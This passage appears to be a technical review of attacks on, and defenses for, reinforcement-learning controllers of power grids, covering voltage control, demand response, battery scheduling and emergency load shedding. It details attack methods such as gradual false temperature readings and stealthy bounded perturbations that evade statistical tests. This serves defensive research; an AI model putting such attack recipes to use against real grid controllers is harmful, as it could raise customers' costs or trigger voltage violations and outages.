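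After this offline stage, the agent continues learning with ordinary SAC on the feeder it will control. This second stage has no adversary, so Liu and Wu average $Q$ over the actions the adversary would have taken and use the result as the agent's starting estimate.

They tested the method on feeders with 33 and 69 buses, with five random seeds for each learning agent. The "real" feeder was another simulation, with different line data from the one used in training. Their violation index squares how far each bus's voltage lies outside the band and adds up the results. The table shows the index, in thousandths, at the moment each controller took over.

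| Controller | 33-bus feeder | 69-bus feeder |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with no offline training | 3.58 | 1.74 |
| Conventional optimizer with inaccurate line data | 2.19 | 1.18 |
| SAC trained offline without an adversary | 1.81 | 0.34 |
| SAC trained offline against the adversary | 1.10 | 0.07 |

The last two rows give a fair measure of the defense, since both agents trained offline and differ mainly in whether an adversary was present. Training with the adversary cut the index by 39% on the 33-bus feeder and by 79% on the 69-bus feeder. It also reduced the spread across seeds on the 33-bus feeder from 0.52 to 0.08. The agent trained with the adversary wasted less power on the 33-bus feeder but 8% more on the 69-bus feeder.

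Some violations still occurred, whereas an optimizer with exact line data would have had none. An index of 1.10 thousandths could mean that one bus is 0.033 per unit outside the band or that eleven buses are each 0.01 per unit outside it, so the index is not comparable with the violation counts of Chung and Zhang.

Liu and Wu warn that an unreasonably strong adversary makes the agent very conservative and its training unstable. In the solar plant example, the required safety margin grows quickly. To keep the voltage at or below 1.05 at the first attempt, the inverter must absorb 41% more reactive power than the modeled amount if both line values may be off by 10%, 92% more at 20%, and 157% more at 30%. The extra absorption wastes power even when the model is right. If the inverter can absorb only twice the modeled amount, errors of 30% leave no safe action. The agent then incurs a penalty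 whatever it does, so it has as little to learn from as the topology agents that trained against outages no action could survive.

The impedances of real lines can deviate only so far, which gives a sensible limit for an adversary that perturbs them. Attacks on measurements have no comparable physical limit, so anyone who trains a controller against them has to choose one by judgment.

### Errors in forecasts

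*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System* (Chen, Cai and Meliopoulos, 2024) presents a DDPG agent that sets voltage regulators, capacitors and solar inverters in advance, using forecasts of the power that each bus will draw or supply. Its inputs also include recent power measurements and the previous device settings, but not voltages.

Chen and colleagues wanted the agent to know how far off each forecast might be. They used *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a forecaster's past errors into an interval around its next forecast. Unlike methods that assume a bell curve, it works without a formula for how the errors are distributed. The calculation has three steps:

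1. Train versions of the forecasting model that each leave out part of the historical data. For each past moment, record the gap between the actual value and a forecast from models that had not seen it. Errors on data a model has already seen would be misleadingly small.
2. Take the most recent $T$ of these errors and find the size that only 5% of them exceed.
3. Add that size to the new forecast for the upper bound, and subtract it for the lower bound.

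In symbols, the interval at time $t$ is

$$C_t=\hat f(x_t)\;\pm\;q_{0.95}\big(|\hat\varepsilon_{t-1}|,\ldots,|\hat\varepsilon_{t-T}|\big)$$

where $\hat f(x_t)$ is the forecast, the $\hat\varepsilon$ are the past errors and $q_{0.95}$ is their 95th percentile. Suppose 95 of the last 100 errors for a solar plant were at most 60 kilowatts. A forecast of 400 kilowatts then gets an interval from 340 to 460. The interval should contain the true output at least 95% of the time, provided that future errors resemble past ones.

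That guarantee applies to one forecast at a time. If a feeder had 20 solar plants with independent errors, all 20 true values would fall inside their intervals only about 36% of the time. Real plants on one feeder share the same clouds, so their errors are related and the actual figure is probably higher, but the intervals still don't bound the worst case for the feeder.

The agent simply receives the bounds as extra inputs. If $s$ is the ordinary state and $y^L$ and $y^U$ are the lower and upper bounds, the new state is

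$$s_{\text{adv}}=(s,\;y^L,\;y^U)$$

and the rest is standard DDPG. Chen and colleagues call the problem an adversarial-state MDP, which is another name for the SA-MDP, and they describe forecast errors as attacks on what the agent observes. But no adversary takes part in the training, and the algorithm never searches for the most harmful false state. Chen and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they wanted to avoid the cost of working out the worst case. Chung and Zhang, in their survey of earlier work, nevertheless describe the method as a min-max form of adversarial training.

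Giving the agent the current level of uncertainty can still help. In the earlier threshold example, a possible error of 0.02 raised the lowest safe threshold from 0.95 to 0.97. A controller with this information can use 0.95 on a clear night, when forecasts are accurate, and 0.97 on a cloudy afternoon, rather than having to use 0.97 all the time.

The tests used half-hourly solar data and London smart-meter data on three standard feeders. Chen and colleagues set aside 8,295 half-hours, about 173 days, for testing. The table gives the violation ratio, the average percentage of phase voltages outside 0.95 to 1.05.

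| Controller | 13-bus feeder | 123-bus feeder | 8500-node feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2.5 | 10.45 | 8.39 |
| SAC | 4.37 | 6.57 | 8.61 |
| Ordinary DDPG | 2.29 | 7.61 | 6.29 |
| DDPG with forecast intervals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conventional optimizer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two DDPG agents had the same network sizes and learning rates, so the intervals are the most likely reason for the difference. However, ordinary DDPG may have been a weak baseline. The learning agents trained on actual load and solar output and received forecasts only in the test, so ordinary DDPG could not learn that its inputs might be wrong. Training an agent on forecasts without the intervals would have shown how much of the gain comes from the intervals.

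The conventional optimizer also had no violations. It needed 4 seconds per decision on the 13-bus feeder and 52 seconds on the 123-bus feeder, which is fast enough for half-hour steps. On the 8500-node feeder it took more than half an hour, while the agent took 66 milliseconds. So the agent does not improve voltage over conventional software on the smaller feeders, and its advantage on the largest one is speed. Its advantage over other learning agents came with higher power losses on every feeder.

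Its safety margin was also thin in places. On the 13-bus feeder, voltages ranged from 0.956 to 1.048, so the highest was within 0.002 of the limit. The reward penalizes violations, but nothing in the method enforces the limit, and a 2026 conference abstract of the same title by Chen, Cai and Meliopoulos accordingly calls the agent's safety constraints "soft". Zero violations over 173 days of ordinary forecast errors is a good result, but larger errors than those in the data could still push a voltage out of the band.

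An attacker could produce such errors easily. The interval is centered on the forecast, so a false forecast shifts the interval too. If someone adds 100 kilowatts to the solar forecast of 400, the agent sees an interval from 440 to 560 and would be confident in it, although the true value lies outside. Against an attacker, the intervals might be worse than no intervals, because they make the agent less cautious on days when the forecasts have recently been accurate.

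### False readings

Yang, Liu and Wu (2024) designed a controller for perturbed readings. According to Chung and Zhang, it uses several SAC agents to coordinate solar inverters and an attention mechanism to identify which agents matter most at a given moment. A policy regularizer, like the one Zhang and colleagues derived for the SA-MDP, limits how far each agent's action probabilities can shift when its reading changes. Chung and Zhang give no violation figures for this controller, so its effect on voltages is unclear from their account.

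A regularizer of this kind limits each agent's reaction separately, but the voltage at the end of a feeder depends on all the reactions together. Suppose the regularizer keeps each of 20 inverters from moving that voltage by more than 0.002 per unit when the inverter's reading is false. An attacker who aligns the errors, as in Dai and colleagues' coordinated attack, could still move the voltage by 0.04 per unit, which is 40% of the permitted band. Penalizing the combined reaction of all the agents would address this weakness more directly, but it would be harder to compute.

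Chung and Zhang also complain that most studies of robust voltage control test their agents only on random perturbations, which would not expose this weakness.

*RobustZero* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea of consistent behavior to agents that plan ahead with a learned model of their environment. Its training encourages the network to represent the situation the same way before and after a perturbation, whether random or worst-case. The paper reports that the method can outperform the best existing defenses across 12 test environments, including three energy systems. A result across such different tasks is encouraging for the method in general but provides little evidence about voltages in particular.

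### Treating tampering as uncertainty

A designer can let the agent account for errors in its readings rather than train it to react less. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Voltage Control under Cyber-Induced Uncertainty* (Sahu and Davis, 2023) does this for transmission grids with three and five generators, where the agent chooses the voltage that each generator should hold. The paper models tampering as partial observability. The agent sees only a reading with a known error distribution, not the true voltage, and it keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible true voltage.

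The model divides the voltage range from 0.9 to 1.1 per unit into levels, 20 in one example. A reading shows the correct level with some fixed probability, a neighboring level with a smaller probability, and any other level with the remaining probability. After each reading, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of every level that would have made the reading likely.

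This handles faulty sensors well but can make a consistent attacker more convincing. Suppose a reading is correct 70% of the time, one level off 20% of the time, and spread evenly over the other 17 levels the remaining 10%. A reading two levels from the truth then has a probability of about 0.6%. When an attacker reports such a level, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of the false level over the true one by about 119. If the true voltage doesn't change and the attacker repeats the false reading, the two readings together multiply the odds by more than 14,000, because the agent treats them as independent evidence even though the attacker wrote both.

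The published results don't test whether robust formulations reduce voltage violations. Sahu and Davis measured how quickly the agents learned and did not report violation counts under attack. On the three-generator grid, a Bayesian version of DQN reached the target reward in 420 steps, while ordinary DQN needed more than 580. The Bayesian version also generally learned faster on the five-generator grid. But its Bayesian part concerns uncertainty about the neural network's weights, not about the voltages, and the algorithm as printed learns directly from the state without any belief update. Its faster learning is therefore not evidence that it resists tampering.

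Exact beliefs would be hard to scale up. With 20 levels per bus, there are 8,000 combinations for three buses but more than $10^{18}$ for fourteen.

A belief can also take into account that an attacker lies for a reason. *Adversarially Robust Reinforcement Learning for Energy Management in Microgrids with Voltage Regulation*, the University of Alberta study that tested direct and incremental commands, adapts such a method from earlier work by Belaire and colleagues. Given a reading $o$, the program samples true states $x$ that could have produced it within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, and gives each one a score:

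$$z(x)=\frac{D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)}{\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)}$$

The numerator measures how much the reading changes the agent's behavior from what it would do at $x$, and the denominator is the largest change that any permitted false reading could cause. A score near 1 means that, if $x$ were the true state, this reading would change the agent's behavior almost as much as any permitted false reading could, while a score near 0 means it would have little effect by comparison. The program then weights each state in proportion to $e^{z(x)}$.

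Suppose the threshold controller, with $T=0.97$, receives a reading of 0.98 that could be off by 0.04. An attacker would gain nothing by falsifying the reading if the true voltage were 1.01, because the controller would not act either way, but at 0.945 the false reading would stop a necessary correction. The method therefore correctly shifts the belief toward low voltages. The shift is mild because scores run from 0 to 1, which limits the most suspicious state to about 2.7 times the weight of the least suspicious one. The method also applies the same suspicion when nobody is attacking, and it needs a 50-step search for each sampled state.

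It is still unclear whether this protects customers, because the attacker in the main test added random noise and did not have the kind of motive the belief assumes.

### Which formulation fits a deliberate attacker?

Whether robust formulations reduce voltage violations depends on what the attacker controls. The formulations of Yang, Liu and Wu and of the Alberta study suit attacks that falsify readings, because their adversary alters the agent's observations. Liu and Wu's agent treats its readings as accurate and learns from them while it runs. An attacker who reports voltages lower than the true ones could therefore gradually teach it to absorb too little reactive power, and it would keep doing so for a while after the attack ended.

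If the attacker takes over some of the inverters instead, Liu and Wu's formulation fits better, because the agent's readings stay accurate but the feeder no longer responds as the model predicts. Their adversary would only need to set the output of the captured inverters instead of the line impedances. Training on impedance errors alone would probably not be enough. In the solar example, a 10% error in both line values raised the voltage by 0.011, while an inverter that supplies the reactive power it should absorb raises it by 0.06, to 1.11.

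Chung and Zhang describe two studies that come close to this version of the game. In one, a PPO agent adjusts the uncompromised devices to restore voltages after an attacker has changed the settings of the others. In the other, an attacking agent searches for the smallest changes to inverter settings that would destabilize a microgrid, and a defending agent trains against it. Chung and Zhang give no violation counts for either study, so adversarial training on falsified readings remains the defense with the most direct evidence against a deliberate attacker.

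## Do the defenses work for demand response and energy scheduling?

In *demand response*, customers shift or cut their consumption to suit the grid. Attacks on demand response and energy scheduling usually cause higher bills, uncomfortable buildings or energy that arrives when nobody needs it, rather than voltage violations. Defenses have modestly reduced these losses in simulation. But in one study of a building's battery, an adversarially trained agent used more energy under some attacks than an ordinary agent did.

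These agents typically decide once an hour, and stored energy carries over from one hour to the next. If false readings cause an agent to empty a battery at noon, the building has to buy expensive power in the evening, even if the attack has stopped by then. But a single mistake rarely causes a failure, because a battery that charges slightly too much wastes only a little money.

The simulators often can't show whether an attack would harm the grid. Li and colleagues require the supply of electricity, heat and gas to match demand, but their model has no voltages or line flows. CityLearn, a simulator of buildings with batteries, also leaves out the wider grid. The coordinated attack that Dai and colleagues tested on dispatch agents caused overvoltage, so the lack of reported voltage violations in the other studies is weak evidence that such attacks are safe for the grid.

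### A false demand for heat

The scheduling agent that Li and colleagues trained reads nine values each hour. The attacker can alter only one of them, the heat demand, and does so by falsifying the indoor temperature from which the system calculates it:

$$\tilde T_t=\Big(1+\lambda\big(1-e^{-a(t-t_0)}\big)\Big)\,T_t$$

Here $T_t$ is the true indoor temperature, $t_0$ is the start of the attack, $\lambda$ is the eventual size of the error and $a$ sets how quickly the error grows. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $a=0.5$ per hour, a true temperature of 21 °C appears as 21.8 °C after one hour and 22.8 °C after four, then approaches 23.1 °C, with no sudden jump for an operator to notice.

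A higher reported indoor temperature leads to more heating, the opposite of how a thermostat responds, because the model calculates the heat needed to hold the building at the reported temperature. That heat is roughly proportional to the gap between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. If it is 21 °C inside and 11 °C outside, overstating the indoor temperature by 10% widens the gap from 10 degrees to 12.1, which raises the calculated heat demand by about 21%.

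An undefended SAC agent responded by running the electric boiler much harder and drawing more on stored heat, while the gas turbine, which also produces heat, ran less. The heat store gives some protection whatever the agent has learned. It holds 180 kilowatt-hours, so a full store could cover 60 kilowatts of false demand for three hours before the boiler had to do more, though the building would still receive heat it didn't need.

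### Limiting the agent's reaction

Li and colleagues formulated the problem as an SA-MDP and added the policy regularizer to SAC, which they call state-adversarial soft actor-critic (SA-SAC). They used convex relaxation to compute a lower limit $l(s)$ and an upper limit $u(s)$ on the agent's average action $\mu(\hat s)$ under any permitted false reading $\hat s$. The action on the true reading, $\mu(s)$, also lies between those limits, so

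$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\|_2^2\;\le\;\|u(s)-l(s)\|_2^2$$

and training reduces the right-hand side. For example, if false readings could put the boiler's output anywhere from 120 to 180 kilowatts, the penalty pushes the network to narrow that range.

The limits come from CROWN-IBP, which blends two calculations. Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes the range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer, which is fast but tends to produce too wide a range. CROWN uses straight-line bounds, which are tighter but take longer to compute. The blend matters because very loose limits would penalize the agent for reactions that no false reading could cause, and make it too passive.

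As with Chung and Zhang's voltage controller, the defense starts partway through training. The agent trains for 500 episodes without the penalty, then for 300 while the perturbation budget grows, and then for 200 at the full budget.

Li and colleagues describe this as adversarial training, but in the printed algorithm the agent always acts on the true state, the program stores the true outcome, and the penalty is added separately. The agent therefore learns to react less to changes in its readings, but it doesn't learn the consequences of acting on a false heat demand. Reacting less could cause problems in cold weather, because a real cold evening raises the heat demand in much the same way as the attack does.

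Under the heat attack, SA-SAC earned a higher reward than ordinary SAC, and its economic performance was 10% better. Li and colleagues gave the same figure when the study appeared in *Applied Energy* in 2025. The gain is useful, but it was measured against a single kind of attack that follows a fixed formula. Unlike PGD, this attack does not search for the readings that would hurt this particular agent most, so the test does not show how the agent would cope with a more capable attacker.

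It is also hard to tell from the 10% whether customers stayed warm. The reward combines profit with separate penalties for having too little heat to meet demand and for having more than customers and the store can take. High profit could therefore offset the penalty for a few cold hours, and Li and colleagues don't report either imbalance separately under attack. An attacker who lowered the temperature reading instead of raising it would make the agent supply too little heat, so comfort would probably suffer more than profit.

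### Attacks on a building's battery

Researchers attacked demand-response agents before anyone tested many defenses on them. *Adversarial Attack for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Demand Response* (2021) searched for harmful readings with particle swarm optimization, which moves many candidate errors step by step toward the best ones found so far. In *The ART of CityLearn*, Broda-Milian (2024) tested a wider range of attacks and then tried to defend against them.

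The agent controls the battery of one building over a simulated year, using recorded weather and consumption data. Every hour it reads 31 values, including the time, the weather, the battery's charge and the building's consumption, and decides how much to charge or discharge. Broda-Milian mainly compared a PPO agent that picks from a fixed list of charging levels with a SAC agent that can pick any level. The scores are relative to the same building without a smart controller, so a score of 0.9 for electricity consumption means a saving of 10%, and a score above 1 means the building would be better off without the agent.

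An attack that only tried to change the PPO agent's action succeeded on about 99% of readings but raised consumption only slightly. The effect on consumption depends on how much the action changes. Suppose the building needs 2 kilowatt-hours in an hour and the agent plans to take all of it from the battery. If the attack makes the battery supply 1.5 instead, the building buys 0.5 kilowatt-hours. If it makes the battery charge by 2 kilowatt-hours, the building buys 4.

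Broda-Milian therefore designed a "bifurcation" attack that targets the choice between charging and discharging. The PPO network gives each charging level $i$ a score $z_i$, and the attack compares the best score on each side. In simplified form, it computes

$$m(s)=\max_{i\,\in\,\text{charge}}z_i(s)\;-\;\max_{j\,\in\,\text{discharge}}z_j(s)$$

and looks for small errors in $s$ that change the sign of $m$. This more than doubled the effect of the simpler attack with similar-sized errors. An even stronger attack used a separate agent, trained to pick the worst action in each state, and falsified the readings until the battery agent took that action. It more than tripled consumption, but the errors it needed were large enough to be obvious.

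An attacker who wants to stay hidden can do much less damage. Broda-Milian limited each error to 3% of a reading's normal range, with a much smaller limit for net electricity consumption, and left the clock and the solar output alone. A statistical test could not distinguish the altered readings from real ones, although their hour-to-hour changes looked different. This attack raised the SAC agent's consumption by nearly 10%, while an attack on the PPO agent that passed the same test raised consumption by only 3%. In both cases the building still did better than it would have without an agent.

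### Making adversarial training work

Broda-Milian defended the discrete PPO agent with ATLA, the alternating training that Zhang and colleagues had tested on simulated robots. A SAC adversary falsified the agent's readings.

The main difficulty was deciding how strong the adversary should be. Broda-Milian first let it choose the size of the errors it added to the readings and reduced its reward as they grew, but the errors stayed about ten times as large as those in the other attacks. Broda-Milian then set a fixed limit on the error in each reading, based on how much that reading normally changes from hour to hour. The table shows how the results depended on the settings.

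| Change to the training | Result |
|---|---|
| Limits set from the largest normal hourly changes | The agent stopped using the battery |
| Limits cut to about 60% of that | The agent reduced consumption again |
| Limits halved once more | The adversary was too weak to affect the agent |
| Each side trains for 100 episodes per turn instead of 20 | The agent performed better |
| The agent takes the first turn, against an untrained adversary | The best agent of all |

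An agent that never uses the battery can't be tricked into misusing it, but it also saves no energy. This resembles the line-outage experiments, where agents learned little from an opponent too strong for them to survive. The last row of the table suggests that starting against a weaker adversary helps, since an untrained adversary produces roughly random errors.

Even the reduced limits let the adversary misreport the battery's charge by 32% of its capacity, so a half-full battery could appear to be anywhere from 18% to 82% full. The adversary could also misreport the electricity price by about half of the price's range.

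The same method failed with a SAC agent. The agent's learning collapsed at the reduced limits. At half those limits, the agent adapted to the adversary, but its learning collapsed after the adversary updated. According to Broda-Milian, an earlier CityLearn study found alternating training effective when both the agent and the adversary used SAC, so the failure may come from the settings as much as from the algorithm.

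### Less damage, but not fewer successful attacks

A learned adversary had almost no effect on the best ATLA agent, even if the agent had not trained against it. Attacks that use the network's gradients were more effective. The simpler one changed the ATLA agent's action on 99.0% of readings, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary agent. The hidden bifurcation attack succeeded more often against the ATLA agent (44.7% of readings) than against the ordinary agent (39.0%).

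However, each successful attack did less damage. Broda-Milian explains that ATLA teaches a better policy but does not make the neural network harder to fool. This fits Zhang and colleagues' distinction between a bad plan and an erratic network. Broda-Milian did not combine ATLA with a policy regularizer, although that combination gave the best results on the simulated robots.

Whether the smaller damage made ATLA worthwhile depends on the measure. Before any attack, the ATLA agent saved less energy than the ordinary agent, and under the simpler attack it still consumed more in total. Under attack, it did better than the ordinary agent on cost, daily peak and *ramping*, which measures how much consumption changes from one hour to the next. Broda-Milian does not recommend ATLA in general for this task, but suggests that it might suit a large storage facility whose consumption could affect the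 grid.

The defense looks more useful against a transfer attack, which requires only a record of the agent's past readings and actions. When Broda-Milian combined such an attack with the bifurcation method, it caused less than half as much extra consumption for the ATLA agent as for the ordinary one. Transfer attacks also need larger changes to the readings. To cancel the ordinary PPO agent's savings, the attacker had to alter readings by about 13% of their range, more than four times the largest change that could stay hidden.

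Broda-Milian estimated how strongly each reading influenced the two agents. The ATLA agent relied more on the time of day, which the adversary could not falsify, and less on the battery's charge and the building's current consumption, which it could. This shift accounts for part of the agent's protection, and it is a reasonable strategy because consumption follows a daily pattern. It probably also explains some of the lost savings, since it is hard to manage a battery well while paying little attention to how full it is. It also creates a new risk, because an attacker who found a way to change the clock could mislead the ATLA agent more than the other agent.

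### Fixed charging levels

Restricting the agent to fixed charging levels was simpler than adversarial training and helped more. Under the hidden attack, Broda-Milian's PPO agent with fixed levels suffered about a quarter of the damage of a PPO agent that could choose any level. Without attacks, it performed as well as the SAC agent, so the extra robustness caused no visible loss in performance. This is probably because a small change in the network's scores often leaves the same level ranked highest, while an agent with a continuous output shifts its action a little with every error.

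The continuous PPO agent's greater vulnerability might come partly from its training, since it needed 80 times as many episodes and a different reward function to reach a similar level of consumption. The SAC agent was also much more vulnerable than the discrete PPO agent. This supports the explanation that continuous actions make agents more vulnerable but does not settle it, because SAC is a different algorithm.

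The result fits the University of Alberta's microgrid experiments, in which small incremental commands protected voltages better than robust training did. Designers can choose the form of an agent's commands before training, without predicting what an attacker will do.

It may not help with every device, though. A battery has many charging levels, and moving to a neighboring one does little harm. An air conditioner or a water heater may only switch on or off, so any attack that changes the agent's decision switches its entire consumption on or off. Broda-Milian expects the share of successful attacks to translate directly into extra consumption for such devices.

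### Several buildings at once

When each building in a district has its own agent, a building that reacts to a false reading changes the total demand on the shared supply, and the other agents may then react to that change. According to *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023), a single adversarial agent raised the ramping of a group of demand-response agents by 41.43% compared with no attack.

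Ramping can get worse even if total consumption stays the same. A district that uses 3 megawatt-hours in each of four hours has no ramping, while one that alternates between 1 and 5 uses the same total but has hour-to-hour changes that add up to 12 megawatt-hours. Power plants have to follow those changes, so a defense that protects only the total energy bill could fail to prevent this damage.

Zeng, Qiu and Sun (2022) worked on a defense for this setting in *Resilience enhancement of multi-agent reinforcement learning-based demand response against adversarial attacks*. The 41.43% figure probably comes from their experiment. It measures the harm to undefended agents, so it doesn't show how much of the increase their defense removed.

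Attacks on larger groups could also do more than raise electricity bills. If an attacker made 10,000 home batteries charge at 5 kilowatts when they should have been discharging at 5, demand would jump by 100 megawatts. If the grid were already near capacity, this could contribute to an outage. CityLearn doesn't simulate the power grid, which Broda-Milian considers its greatest limitation for studying this kind of attack. Broda-Milian suggests repeating the experiments in a simulator that includes line overloads and frequency changes.

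## Can a controller be protected without training it against attacks?

To some extent it can. Two simple additions to an already trained agent, repairing its readings and limiting its commands, have reduced the harm from attacks in small grid simulations. Two other methods have more theory behind them, but researchers do not appear to have tested either on a power grid. Policy smoothing adds random noise to the readings and gives a guarantee about the worst possible attack. Robust distillation copies the agent into a less sensitive network. Both have worked in video games, and smoothing has also worked on simple control tasks.

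Defenses that don't train on attacks are attractive because adversarial training requires the designer to choose an attacker in advance. Chung and Zhang's voltage agent, for example, had no violations under the FGSM attack it trained on but 257 under PGD. Defenses without this training can't overfit to a particular attack, although they may still be vulnerable to some attacks.

### Replacing suspect readings

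The most direct evidence from power grids concerns load shedding, where an agent has only seconds to act after a fault. In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Emergency Control*, Wan, Zeng and Sun simulated the IEEE 39-bus system with a SAC agent that can cut load at three buses. The agent's input is the voltage at four buses and the share of load still connected at three, both at the current moment and at several earlier ones.

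The attacks push the agent toward shedding no load, so that voltages stay low. Wan and colleagues measured the damage with the *bad-recovery ratio*, the fraction of time a voltage is below the required recovery curve. Ordinary attacks, which push the agent away from its usual action in no particular direction, raised this ratio only to 0.009, from 0.007 with no attack. Attacks that aimed for no load shedding changed the readings by the same average amount but raised the ratio to between 0.27 and 0.39.

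The defense relies on true readings changing little from one moment to the next. Attackers tend to concentrate on the latest reading, which influences the agent most, so the program replaces the latest set of readings with the stored set that differs most from it. If a bus has read 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86 per unit and an attacker then reports 0.95, the program replaces 0.95 with 0.84, and the agent keeps shedding load. The program picks the most distant reading because an attacker may have shifted some of the earlier ones too, and the most distant is the least likely to be false. A variant swaps the two readings, so the false one stays in the input but in an older position where it matters less.

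The table gives the bad-recovery ratio under the five targeted attacks. The last two use JSMA, which alters only the few readings that most influence the action. With momentum, each step of the search for a false reading partly keeps the previous step's direction.

| Attack | No defense | Replace the latest reading | Swap the two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.269 | 0.007 | 0.143 |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.394 | 0.159 | 0.032 |
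| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 0.369 | 0.132 | 0.145 |
| JSMA | 0.362 | 0.082 | 0.176 |
| JSMA with momentum | 0.361 | 0.083 | 0.177 |
| Average | 0.351 | 0.093 | 0.135 |

Replacing the reading cut the average ratio by almost three quarters, to 0.093, with only a small loss of reward when nobody was attacking. It also helped DQN and PPO agents that faced attacks designed on the SAC agent. Still, the ratio was about 13 times what it was without an attack, and swapping worked much better against iterated FGSM. Wan and colleagues can apply the defense at a random share of the steps to make it harder to predict. When they replaced the reading at every step, the ratio fell below 0.05, so the figures in the table probably come from a lower share.

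An attacker who knows the rule is a more serious problem. Wan and colleagues argue that such an attacker would gain little, because spreading the changes evenly over all readings weakens the attack, and altering an older reading may not affect the defense. They did not test this, and the second point looks doubtful. Suppose the voltage is stuck at 0.80 and the attacker reports 0.86 once, then leaves the readings alone. At the next step the latest reading is a true 0.80, and the stored reading furthest from it is the false 0.86, so the program puts 0.86 in the latest position. It repeats this at every step until the false reading drops out of the stored history. One false reading then misleads the agent for several steps, when it might have had little effect on an undefended agent.

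### Estimating what a reading should be

A program can estimate each reading from the other measurements instead of from the bus's own history. The 2024 study *Detection and Mitigation of Cyberattacks on Volt-Var Control* does this with a neural network on a 13-bus feeder. If a received value differs from the estimate by more than 10%, the program uses the estimate. The threshold is that high because the neural network is only about 90% accurate.

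A 10% threshold is far too loose for voltages, because the whole permitted band, from 0.95 to 1.05, is only that wide. If the true voltage is 0.94 and the network estimates it perfectly, an attacker can still report 1.03, a difference of 9.6%, and make a real violation look like a healthy bus. Lowering the threshold without improving the estimator would cause the program to overwrite many correct readings.

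Detection also takes time. *Artificial Intelligence based Approach for Identification and Mitigation of Cyber-Attacks* (2024) describes a detector for wide-area control, in which distant generators share measurements to damp oscillations. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces imitation data and another, the discriminator, learns to score how genuine data looks. In one test, a random 12% bias on the shared measurements drove the system toward growing oscillations. The discriminator's score dropped below its alarm threshold as the attack began, and a redesigned controller then damped the oscillations. The detector averages its score over four samples to avoid false alarms. Averaging over fewer than three does little to prevent them, and averaging over more than six can delay the alarm. A voltage controller that acts once an hour could wait for a longer average,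 but a load-shedding agent could not.

Other systems try to restore the data after an alarm. *Identification and Correction of False Data Injection Attacks against AC State Estimation* (2020) uses a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to recover a clean signal from a corrupted one. *Detection and Imputation based Two-Stage Denoising Diffusion Power System Measurement Recovery* (2023) fills in measurements that a detector has discarded as contaminated. According to that paper, an attacker needs to know only part of the grid to construct false data that pass the usual plausibility checks.

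All of these work on the data before a controller reads it, so in principle they could also protect a learned agent. The clearest test of this used simulated robots. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022) puts a detector and a denoiser in front of an unchanged policy and tests the combination against four known attacks. Grid measurements might be easier to repair than a robot's, because physical laws tie each voltage to the flows around it. But an attacker who can falsify a whole region's measurements so that they still obey those laws removes that advantage.

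### Limiting the commands

Besides repairing the agent's input, a designer can restrict its output. Kumar and Ravikumar did this with an actor-critic agent on the 13-bus feeder in *Deep RL-based Volt-VAR Control and Attack Resiliency for DER-integrated Distribution Grids*. The agent sets a battery, two capacitors and three voltage regulators once an hour for a day. There were 472 voltage violations without the agent and 11 with it.

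The attacker in this experiment leaves the readings alone and tampers with the commands on their way to the devices. Corrupting the capacitor commands caused 49 violations, the regulator commands 81 and the battery commands 345. Corrupting all of them caused 840, which is worse than having no controller. The defense clips each command $a$, including the attacker's change $\delta$, to a fixed range:

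$$a'=\min\big(\max(a+\delta,\,10),\,20\big)$$

With this limit in place, the violations fell from 840 to 0.

That is fewer than the agent had without any attack, which suggests that the result came mostly from the limits. If battery and regulator settings run from 0 to 32, as they would for a regulator with 16 steps in each direction, the range from 10 to 20 keeps them fairly close to neutral. Capacitors can only be on or off, so it's unclear how the limits apply to them. Kumar and Ravikumar chose the limits by trial and error and ran a single simulated day. They did not try holding every device at a fixed setting inside the range, which would have shown whether the agent still contributed anything.

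The limits may also be too narrow on other days. A feeder with strong midday sun and a heavy evening load can need a regulator near one end of its range, and a clipped agent could not move it there. The clipping also has to happen after the attacker's tampering, so it belongs in the device or its local controller. Clipping in the control center would not help if the attacker is on the communication line.

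Clipping should also help against falsified readings, because a false reading can harm the grid only through the commands it leads the controller to issue. Small incremental commands gave similar protection in the University of Alberta's experiments.

### Adding noise to get a guarantee

The defenses above don't guarantee a minimum level of performance against a new attack. *Policy smoothing* provides such a guarantee against falsified readings. At each step, the agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every reading before passing it to the policy. An attacker's shift that is small compared with $\sigma$ then barely changes the distribution of readings the policy receives.

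Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a theorem. The attacker has one budget $B$ for the whole episode and may spend it as it likes:

$$B=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\|\epsilon_t\|_2^2}$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ lists the changes to all readings at step $t$. Suppose that an episode with noise but no attacker succeeds with probability at least $p$. "Success" can be any yes-or-no outcome, such as a day without voltage violations. Then under any attack within the budget,

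$$P(\text{success under attack})\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi(1)$ is about 0.84 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.84)$ is about 1.

The formula can be derived from a simple case in which the outcome depends on a single noisy reading and the agent succeeds whenever the noise stays below some cutoff. For a success rate of $p$, the cutoff must be $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations above the center of the bell curve. An attacker who adds $B$ to the reading moves the curve $B/\sigma$ standard deviations toward the cutoff, so the success rate falls to the value in the formula. The Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that no other rule with the same original success rate does worse under that shift.

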